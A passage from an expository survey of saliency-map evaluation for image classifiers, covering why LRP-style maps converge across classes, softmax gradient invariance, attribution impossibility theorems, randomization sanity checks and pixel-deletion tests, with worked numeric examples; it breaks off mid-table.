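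The positive-only rule of LRP and excitation backprop have a related problem with a different cause. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) write each layer's backward step as a matrix. Each column lists the shares of one upper unit's relevance that go to the units below. Under the positive-only rule, the shares in a column are never negative and add up to one. The map is the product of all the layers' matrices, applied to the relevance at the top.

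Suppose that every layer has two units. The upper unit A passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second, while B passes on 0.4 and 0.6. If three layers share this matrix, the products are

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad Z^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.61&0.52\\0.39&0.48\end{pmatrix},\quad Z^3=\begin{pmatrix}0.583&0.556\\0.417&0.444\end{pmatrix}$$

The left column is the map for A and the right column is the map for B. After one layer, A's relevance is mostly on the first pixel and B's is mostly on the second. After three layers, the first pixel has the most relevance in both maps, and the maps differ by less than 0.03. Each further layer reduces the difference to 30% of its previous value.

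In the limit the columns are proportional, so the matrix has rank one. Any relevance at the top then produces the same pattern at the bottom, and only its strength or sign can change. Saliency maps are usually rescaled for display, which removes the differences in strength.

The theorem of Sixt and colleagues also covers layers with different matrices, as long as the matrices are non-negative, stay bounded and approach a limit. Each column of a product is a non-negative combination of the previous product's columns, so it lies in the cone they span, and this cone keeps narrowing. The theorem excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are at right angles. Non-negative columns are at right angles only if the two upper units share no lower unit. For example, if A passed everything to the first lower unit and B everything to the second, their signals would never mix.

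This exception matters in convolutional layers, where units at distant positions receive input from separate positions in the layer below. With 1-by-1 filters, convergence happens only within each position, and with overlapping 3-by-3 filters it spreads slowly across the image. A map can therefore lose the upper layers' information about details but keep some of their information about location. Sixt and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 when they used the basic rule for the fully connected layers and the α-β rule for the layers below. The upper layers could change the brightness of whole regions but not the fine structure within them.

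A real network has a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with matrices sized like the layers of VGG-16, products of positive matrices converged exponentially, and after seven multiplications the columns were the same to within floating-point precision. To test trained networks, Sixt and colleagues passed pairs of random vectors down from the top in place of the relevance and measured the cosine similarity of each pair's results, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the altered rules.

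This similarity was computed separately at each position in the convolutional layers, so it doesn't rule out differences in brightness between positions. In a more direct comparison, the positive-only rule on VGG-16 produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image.

Of the methods in the comparison, the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT avoided the problem. The basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, and the matrices multiplied to compute a gradient have both positive and negative entries. For example, the matrix with columns (1, 1) and (-1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it, so the columns of every power of the matrix are at right angles. Negative entries don't guarantee this, but they remove the reason for the cone to shrink. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM avoid the problem because they use true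 gradients.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this influence, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the problem. A few negative values may not be enough to prevent convergence. The theorem doesn't cover LRP with α = 2 and a weight of -1 on the negative products, but its maps converged anyway. Raising the weights to 5 and -4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 and made the maps noisier.

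Subtracting the map of an opposing unit, as Zhang and colleagues do in excitation backprop, recovers some class information. In the example above, A's map minus B's after three layers is (0.027, -0.027), which correctly ties A to the first pixel and B to the second. But the subtraction relies on the small difference left between the two maps, and it introduces negative values only at the top layer. Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive to the class again in networks with more fully connected layers.

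### Adding the same function to every class score

True gradients have a different weakness, which comes from the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that one can change the gradients of the class scores without changing any of the network's predictions. Take any differentiable function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every class score. Then

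$$\frac{\exp(S_c+g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k+g)}=\frac{e^{g}\exp S_c}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp S_k}=P_c$$

$$\nabla(S_c+g)=\nabla S_c+\nabla g$$

The first line shows that every probability stays the same for every image, so the accuracy and the training loss also stay the same. The second shows that the gradient changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

Suppose the three-pixel network has a second class whose score is always 0. At the input (2, 1, 1), the first class has a score of 3, a probability of 0.95 and the gradient (3, 1, -4). Adding g(x) = -3·x1 + 4·x3 to both scores changes them to 1 and -2 but leaves the probability at 0.95. The gradient of the first score becomes (0, 1, 0), so the map shows only x2. Gradient times input is also (0, 1, 0), which adds up to the new score of 1, so completeness does not prevent this change in the map.

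A simple version of this change needs no additional units. Adding the same weights to every unit of the final layer adds the same function of the last hidden activations to every class score. More complex functions may need a larger network. Because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, it can't prevent misleading gradients, though the argument doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look structured in practice because the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like.

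Explaining the probability does avoid the problem. Its logarithm has the gradient

$$\nabla \log P_c=\nabla S_c-\sum_k P_k\nabla S_k$$

and because the probabilities add up to one, $\nabla g$ cancels. The cost is that the map again depends on the other classes and suffers from saturation. In the example, the gradient of the probability is only about 0.045 times (3, 1, -4).

The difference between two class scores, $S_c - S_d$, also cancels $g$ and avoids the saturation that the softmax adds. However, it explains only why the network scores class c above class d, and it requires choosing d. Because of implementation invariance, integrated gradients must give two networks with identical probabilities the same attributions for the probability, but it can give them different attributions for the class score.

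### What a complete attribution leaves undetermined

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) shows that two such properties, completeness and linearity, guarantee little. Its theorem covers every method that has both. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

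The task is to infer from the attributions what the model does when one feature changes by up to some amount δ. For instance, a user might want to know whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score, or whether the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect the output at all. The user has two hypotheses and may choose between them with any rule based on the attributions. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the rule accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that the rule rejects the first. The theorem says that

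$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

for every rule. A coin flip already achieves 0.5 on both.

The theorem assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that follow any behaviour the user might ask about within δ of the input and continue as piecewise linear functions outside that range. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this. Linear models can't, and their attributions do reveal the behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range.

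A single pixel is enough to show the construction. Suppose the pixel's value is 1, the baseline is 0 and δ = 0.1. Any method that satisfies completeness must then give the pixel an attribution of f(1) - f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | score rises |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | score falls |
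| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | score rises |

Models A, B and C get the same attribution but respond differently to a brighter pixel. Models A and D behave identically near the input but get different attributions. One can combine any local behaviour with any attribution by changing f(0), so a rule that uses only the attribution can't distinguish the hypotheses.

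I think the integrated gradients attributions in the table are all correct as measures of contribution relative to the baseline. The theorem is about something closer to sensitivity, so I find the result less surprising than its title suggests. But people do read attributions as measures of sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trials study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome, and model D shows why that doesn't follow.

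Completeness also does not guarantee that a pixel's attribution equals the change in the output when that pixel is set to its baseline value. The two are equal when there is only one pixel, but they may differ when several pixels interact, as in the three-pixel network.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be far from it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove a result about averages, for simple polynomials with a random coefficient. For example, if f(x) = ax² - x and the baselines average 0 and their squares average 0.6, then at x = 1 the slope is 2a - 1 and the attribution is 0.4a - 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution.

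They also tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each dataset they trained ten networks and changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing at inferring which direction of change in a pixel raised the output and whether that pixel mattered more than most.

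The gradient and SmoothGrad did no better on these images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. This is surprising because, as the paper argues, the gradient should answer such questions for small enough changes. How small depends on the network, whose output may be flat at the image and change slope just beyond it. The task may also partly explain the result, since a single pixel hardly affects an image classifier's output. Bilodeau and colleagues found that smaller changes sometimes didn't alter the output at all within floating-point precision. The image experiments are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that completeness caused the failure.

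Their remedy is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, choose n random values for it within the range, run the model on each and see whether the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs already give a sensitivity of 92%.

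The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. If the number keeps growing at this rate, a patch of 100 pixels would need around 10^40 runs. In practice one would try a few plausible replacements for the whole patch, which takes far fewer runs but loses the guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof of when more efficient methods of this kind work, including the perturbation search of Fong and Vedaldi.

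### Rankings of correlated features

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network can often use either one. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a result about correlated features, but its scope is narrower. They ask whether retraining a model changes the ranking of its features by overall importance, measured for example by the average size of each feature's SHAP values over a dataset.

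No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if retraining can reverse which of two features the model relies on more. Here "complete" means that the ranking decides every pair, not that the attributions add up to the score. For the proof, suppose one trained model relies more on feature j and another relies more on feature k. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. A stable ranking must then put j first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second.

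Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the premise, but only experiments can show whether retraining reverses the order in practice. In their main example, a set of breast-cancer measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained decision-tree models. In loan data, features with correlations of up to 0.86 never swapped, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 models, which produces near-ties between interchangeable features.

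The theorem matters for saliency maps mainly when someone wants to learn about a task rather than about one network. If two equally accurate networks rely on different pixels, faithful maps should differ, and an average of the maps would describe neither network. The experiments mostly use tabular data, so they don't show how often retraining would change the saliency map for a photograph.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness and linearity aren't enough for a method to reveal how a model will respond to a change in its input. The preprint's introduction also misstates this earlier theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both.

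## Tests that scramble the network or its labels

The proofs in the previous section apply to random weights or to very deep networks, so they don't establish how the methods behave on a particular trained classifier. One way to check is to replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

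### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test randomizes the weights in one of two ways. Cascading randomization starts with the top layer and works down, computing a new map after each step, until every layer is random. Independent randomization scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, to show which layers a map depends on.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. They scrambled its weights in 17 blocks. They also tested two smaller networks, one with two convolutional layers and one with only fully connected layers, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

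In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 8, and trained the smaller networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. A network can only do this by memorizing the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network on the same test images. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would explain nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

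### Measuring the similarity of two maps

The outcome depends partly on how one compares the maps. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map from lowest to highest attribution and correlates the ranks. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues computed it both with the signed attributions and with their absolute values.

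The two versions of the correlation can give opposite results, even in the three-pixel network. Gradient times input gives (6, 1, -4). If randomizing the top layer changes its weights from 2, -1 and 1 to -1, 2 and 1, the map becomes (-6, 1, 5). By absolute value, both maps rank x1 first, x3 second and x2 last, so the correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the order reverses and the correlation is -1. In a large network, random weights flip about half of the signs, which brings the signed correlation close to 0.

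The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing and compares local patterns. It moves a small window, 5 by 5 pixels in this case, over both maps and computes

$$\frac{2m_1m_2+k_1}{m_1^2+m_2^2+k_1}\cdot\frac{2v_{12}+k_2}{v_1+v_2+k_2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two maps' means within the window, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their variances, $v_{12}$ is their covariance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. Identical windows score 1. If the patterns are unrelated, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. But if both windows are almost flat, $k_2$ dominates the second factor and pushes it towards 1, so smooth maps can look similar by this measure even when they highlight different things.

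For the ImageNet maps, Adebayo and colleagues also correlated the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs, and all the measures were close to zero.

### What the tests found

When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map did not change, however many layers they randomized. Neither did the map from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. They also tested an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. They could hardly distinguish guided backpropagation's map for the trained network from its map for a network with completely random weights. This agrees with the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation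 approximately returns the input image.

For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird's outline after several blocks had been randomized, and the absolute rank correlation stayed high. But the signed correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone looking at a map of absolute values would still see a bird and might reasonably conclude that the network had recognized it.

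Shuffling the labels gave similar results. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed considerably. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly this time, but still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input kept the shape of the digit but changed the signs of the attributions.

Grad-CAM's result is less clear than this summary suggests. Adebayo and colleagues list it among the methods that pass, but by SSIM its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did. This is probably an effect of the measure, because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, which leaves most of the 5-by-5 windows that SSIM compares nearly flat.

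### Why the outlines survive

Multiplying by the input explains much of what happens to integrated gradients and gradient times input. An MNIST digit has a background of zeros, so any gradient, including a random one, gives a product of zero in the background and usually something else on the strokes. The digit's shape therefore comes from the picture. For a linear model and a black baseline, integrated gradients is exactly the input times the weights, and random weights return a noisy copy of the image. (The printed derivation by Adebayo and colleagues gives half this value, which would violate completeness, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

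In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion about multiplying by the input and also found that the results for images don't carry over directly to text.

Even without this multiplication, a convolutional network with random weights can produce edges. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU at every position, and an output $\ell$ that adds up all the activations. Its gradient at a pixel is

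$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $w_{km}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 at positions where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient therefore depends only on which units near the pixel are active.

A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose a filter computes ReLU(2·x - y), where y is the pixel to the right of x, and the row changes from dark to bright with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. Every unit within the dark part is active, because 2·1 - 1 = 1, and so is every unit in the bright part. Only the unit that straddles the edge is off, since 2·1 - 5 = -3. If the row continues unchanged on both sides, the gradient of the summed outputs is 1, 1, -1, 2, 1, 1. It is constant in the uniform areas and differs at the edge, although the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar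 may happen in deeper networks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that in their pictures, SmoothGrad's map turns into a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise as the weights become random.

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found the two strikingly similar, especially for maps from guided backpropagation and its variants. When they blanked out everything in an image except its edges, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced much the same maps as for the original image.

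The comparison is a good reason not to judge maps by eye. Objects have edges, so an edge detector will usually mark something that seems relevant to the label. A person who knows the picture shows a bird will see the beak and wings in the output and may assume the network based its decision on them.

### What follows from a pass or a fail

The tests check for invariances, which are changes to the network or the data that leave the map unchanged. Whether an invariance disqualifies a method depends on what the method is used for. A method whose maps don't depend on the learned weights cannot help find out what went wrong in training. It could still help in studying the architecture, because even an untrained convolutional network responds to images in a structured way. Mopuri and colleagues valued backtracking on an untrained network for roughly this reason.

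A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. It shows that the map depends on the weights in some way, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues implies that a program that drew fresh random noise for every map would pass with an almost perfect score.

Researchers can also modify a failing method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient times input and LRP by comparing the gradients of all the class scores and setting some pixels to zero. There are good reasons to consider the other classes, but passing the test doesn't establish that the remaining pixels are the ones the network used. The paper says only that the change "possibly" improves the maps, and it calls for less disruptive tests.

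Later work has mostly questioned what a fail means.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a sound method fail the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an untrained network may respond to the strokes because nothing else is there, while a trained network responds to them because they determine the label. The two networks' saliency maps would then look alike even if the method described both networks correctly. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both the trained network and the images used in the test.

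They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look at something that an untrained one would not single out:

- In the first task, half of the MNIST images had one half of the digit erased, and the network had to decide whether an image was complete.
- In the second, most digits had a rectangle or a circle next to them. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy.
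- In the third, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two came from the classes that determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77%.

Guided backpropagation passed on all three tasks. Its maps for complete digits differed clearly between the trained and the untrained network. In the second task, its maps highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other. In the third, they highlighted the espresso when the network had been trained on the task, but both photographs when the network was random or had only its original ImageNet training. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

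These experiments refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but the differences are large. The results are also compatible with the theory, which allows trained filters to block patches irrelevant to the task.

However, the experiments compare different networks, so they do not show that guided backpropagation can explain why a single network prefers one class to another, which Nie and colleagues found it did poorly. They also do not change the result for Inception v3. Applied to an ordinary photograph, guided backpropagation still produces a map that would look the same if the network had learned nothing.

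The results depend on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored the changes in the saliency maps by eye on 15 detections. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. The methods differed only on Faster R-CNN, where both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of integrated gradients scored 5.

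Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable of the three. But they point out that it has no ReLU, so guided backpropagation discards no negative values and is the same as the gradient. Guided backpropagation's good score on this model is therefore weak evidence about the method as people normally use it. On Faster R-CNN, randomizing the weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM, another example of the measure affecting the result.

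### Noise and surviving activations

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do worse than gradient methods when the weights are randomized, but they did better when Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the network's output fell. Several members of the group had developed LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but their two explanations for the contradiction can be checked independently.

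One explanation is noise. In the SSIM formula, a covariance of zero leaves at most

$$\frac{k_2}{v_1+v_2+k_2}$$

With a typical value of 0.0009 for $k_2$ and a variance of 0.05 in both maps, this is less than 0.01. A map of pure noise therefore gets an excellent score, and a noisy method has an advantage over a clean one. Some of the gradient's apparent sensitivity to the weights may be the fluctuation that SmoothGrad was designed to average out.

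The other explanation is the order of randomization. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still compute the same activations, and the strongest of these still tend to dominate the output. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single unit with random weights. Suppose the unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 3%. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization.

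Networks with skip connections retain even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, because the skip path carried most of the signal around the scrambled layer. LRP's maps barely changed, which was correct because the network was still doing nearly the same thing. A method whose map changed completely would have scored better on the randomization test, even though it would have been less faithful to the network.

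This is a convincing objection to ranking methods by how quickly their maps change, but it doesn't explain the original finding about guided backpropagation. Once every layer is random, there are no trained activations left to preserve, and the map of the X-ray still looked the same. Binder and colleagues accept that scrambling the weights should change an explanation, but they recommend using the test only to establish whether it does, without comparing the methods that pass.

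Whether a method passes can also depend on whether the signs of its attributions are kept. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, showing that the method passes with the signs kept. This agrees with the signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues reported, so the dispute is mainly about how people display the maps.

### Revised tests

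*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revisions. Before comparing maps, the smooth version averages those of 50 noisy copies of the image to reduce noise, much as SmoothGrad does. It also randomizes from the bottom up, so that trained features don't survive in the lower layers.

The averaging made the gradient methods look less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But it reduced the largest SSIM gap between methods only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise that averaging can remove seems to explain only about a tenth of the gap.

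The other revision, the efficient version, avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of a map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are evenly spread. The score is the relative rise in entropy once the whole network is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map of the random network. For example, if 70% of the pixels fall into one of four bins and 10% into each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If randomization spreads them evenly, it rises to 1.39, and the score is 0.47.

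The rankings changed considerably under this test, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad. But a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If randomizing the weights moved all the highlights from a dog to the sofa beside it, the entropy would stay the same and the test would detect no change. Random maps usually scored lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP.

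Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves, checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best test in each of 16 settings scored between 0.55 and 0.74. One of the revisions beat the original every time, though often by less than a standard deviation. Every saliency method's output changed at least somewhat when the weights were random, so all the methods pass if any change counts. To separate the methods that Adebayo and colleagues separated, someone has to decide how much change is enough.

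*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats gradients and the α-β rules of LRP as distributions over paths from the output back to the pixels, and measures the distance between the trained network's distribution and the randomized network's. This distance can be large even when the two maps look alike. Measuring it is useful for studying a backward rule, but doesn't help someone who sees only the map.

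### The tests in recent papers

Papers that introduce or apply a saliency method now often include a randomization test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity. The details of the test vary so much that scores from different papers are rarely comparable. For example, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers and computes the score on 32 images as one minus the absolute correlation.

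Some papers conclude too much from passing a randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a type of transformer with built-in maps, finds that they change under cascading randomization, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights. *LAYER* (2025), a medical study of which tissue layers are linked to low back pain, relies on a drop in the average size of the attributions after randomization. But random weights may produce smaller outputs and therefore smaller attributions, without changing which tissue ranks first.

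A single average can also hide layers whose scrambling barely changes the map. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports that its maps depend strongly on the model, and most correlations in its table are indeed low. But scrambling only the fourth layer produced a map that had a correlation of 0.92 with the original. Either the map doesn't reflect what that layer does or the layer contributes little for this input. Checking how much the model's output changed would help tell which.

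*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test for a narrower purpose. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, so it randomized all the network's weights to check whether the maps showed more than edges. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the maps from before and after randomization had a correlation of 0.28, and their highlighted regions had an overlap of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is therefore unlikely to be just an edge detector, though some of the maps' structure evidently survives randomization.

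*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complement to others. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) use cascading randomization to check that their Grad-CAM maps depend on more than the edges in the image. They also delete and restore pixels to find out whether the network needs the signing hand.

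## Tests that remove pixels

Removal tests check whether the network needed the pixels that a map highlights. Unlike randomization tests, which check whether the map depends on the network's weights, removal tests keep the network fixed and change the image. If the highlighted pixels supported the class, removing them first should lower the class score quickly.

### Deletion and insertion curves

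The idea dates from the 2015 paper in which Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation. They called it pixel flipping. According to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), it showed that their heat maps of handwritten digits had found the properties that determined the classifier's decision. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, removed whole regions instead of single pixels, starting with the region that the map ranks highest. They score a map by the average fall in the output, which they call the AOPC (area over the perturbation curve):

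$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(s(x^{(0)})-s(x^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of removals. A large value means that the score fell early.

The most common version today comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Its deletion curve records the class probability as pixels are removed in order of importance, and a small area under the curve is good. Its insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted an alternative to comparing maps with hand-drawn boxes around objects, which take a lot of work to draw and can't show what caused the network's decision.

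The three-pixel network is small enough to compute the whole deletion curve, setting each removed pixel to zero:

| Map | Order of removal | Score at the start | After one pixel | After two | After three | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (6, 1, -4) | x1, x2, x3 | 3 | -2 | -1 | 0 | 3 |
| Absolute gradient (3, 1, 4) | x3, x1, x2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Gradient times input does as well as any removal order could, while the absolute gradient removes x3 first, which doubles the score. The plain gradient, (3, 1, -4), would also remove x1 first and x3 last, so the difference comes entirely from dropping the sign. The absolute gradient correctly ranks the pixels by sensitivity, but x3 counts against the class, and a deletion test scores maps higher when they put the supporting pixels first. Insertion also favors gradient times input, with scores of 0, 4, 6 and 3, compared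 with 0, -1, 2 and 3 for the absolute gradient.

Both curves depend only on the order of the pixels. LRP's positive-only rule gives the map (2, 1, 0), which produces the same curves as (6, 1, -4) even though it doesn't show that x3 counts against the class. A map of (100, 2, 1), which would count x3 as evidence for the class, would score just as well. A good deletion score therefore can't confirm that the sizes or signs of the attributions are right.

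Researchers also differ in how much of the curves they use. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, so their scores depend only on the highest-ranked pixels.

### Lost evidence or a damaged image

The training data for a network usually doesn't include photographs with hundreds of blacked-out pixels. The network's output on such an image may fall because the evidence is gone or because the image is unlike its training data, and the deletion curve looks the same in both cases.

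*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested how much this matters with a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. The study removed patches from the test scans in steps of 5% and compared four kinds of removal. "Black" and "white" set a patch to a constant far outside the range of intensities in the test scans. A third kind used the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch in its computation, so the patch needs no replacement value. These are the areas under the deletion curve for three of the methods and for a random order, where lower is better:

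| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The best method with black patches is Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across layers. It barely beats a random order, whereas the gap with attention masking is 0.176. All the scores in the black column are close to one third, which is the average a network would get over the three classes if it gave every scan the same probabilities. Once black patches were added, the network probably lost the ability to tell the classes apart almost immediately, whichever patches were removed first.

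According to the study, replacing pixels with any fixed intensity makes the methods look random, but its figures support this only for black. With white patches, Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.077.

The ranking also depends on the replacement. Gradient Attention Rollout comes first with black patches, Grad-CAM comes first with white patches and with the lowest intensity, and the two tie under attention masking. Their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so this reversal could be chance. The change in HiResCAM's result is more informative, since the method does no better than a random order with black patches but clearly better with attention masking.

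Another comparison in the study suggests that deletion can detect class sensitivity. When the study averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, the score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. However, the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, and results from the small network show that losing the sign can do a lot of damage on its own.

The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The comparison is still valid, because a map should be faithful to a poor network as well as a good one, but the methods may rank differently on a more accurate network.

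### Maps that did worse than a random order

The study of plant diseases by Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, produced a stranger result. They trained a small convolutional network to recognize diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, then tested Grad-CAM and a sharper variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 images:

| Test | The two methods | Random order |
|---|---|---|
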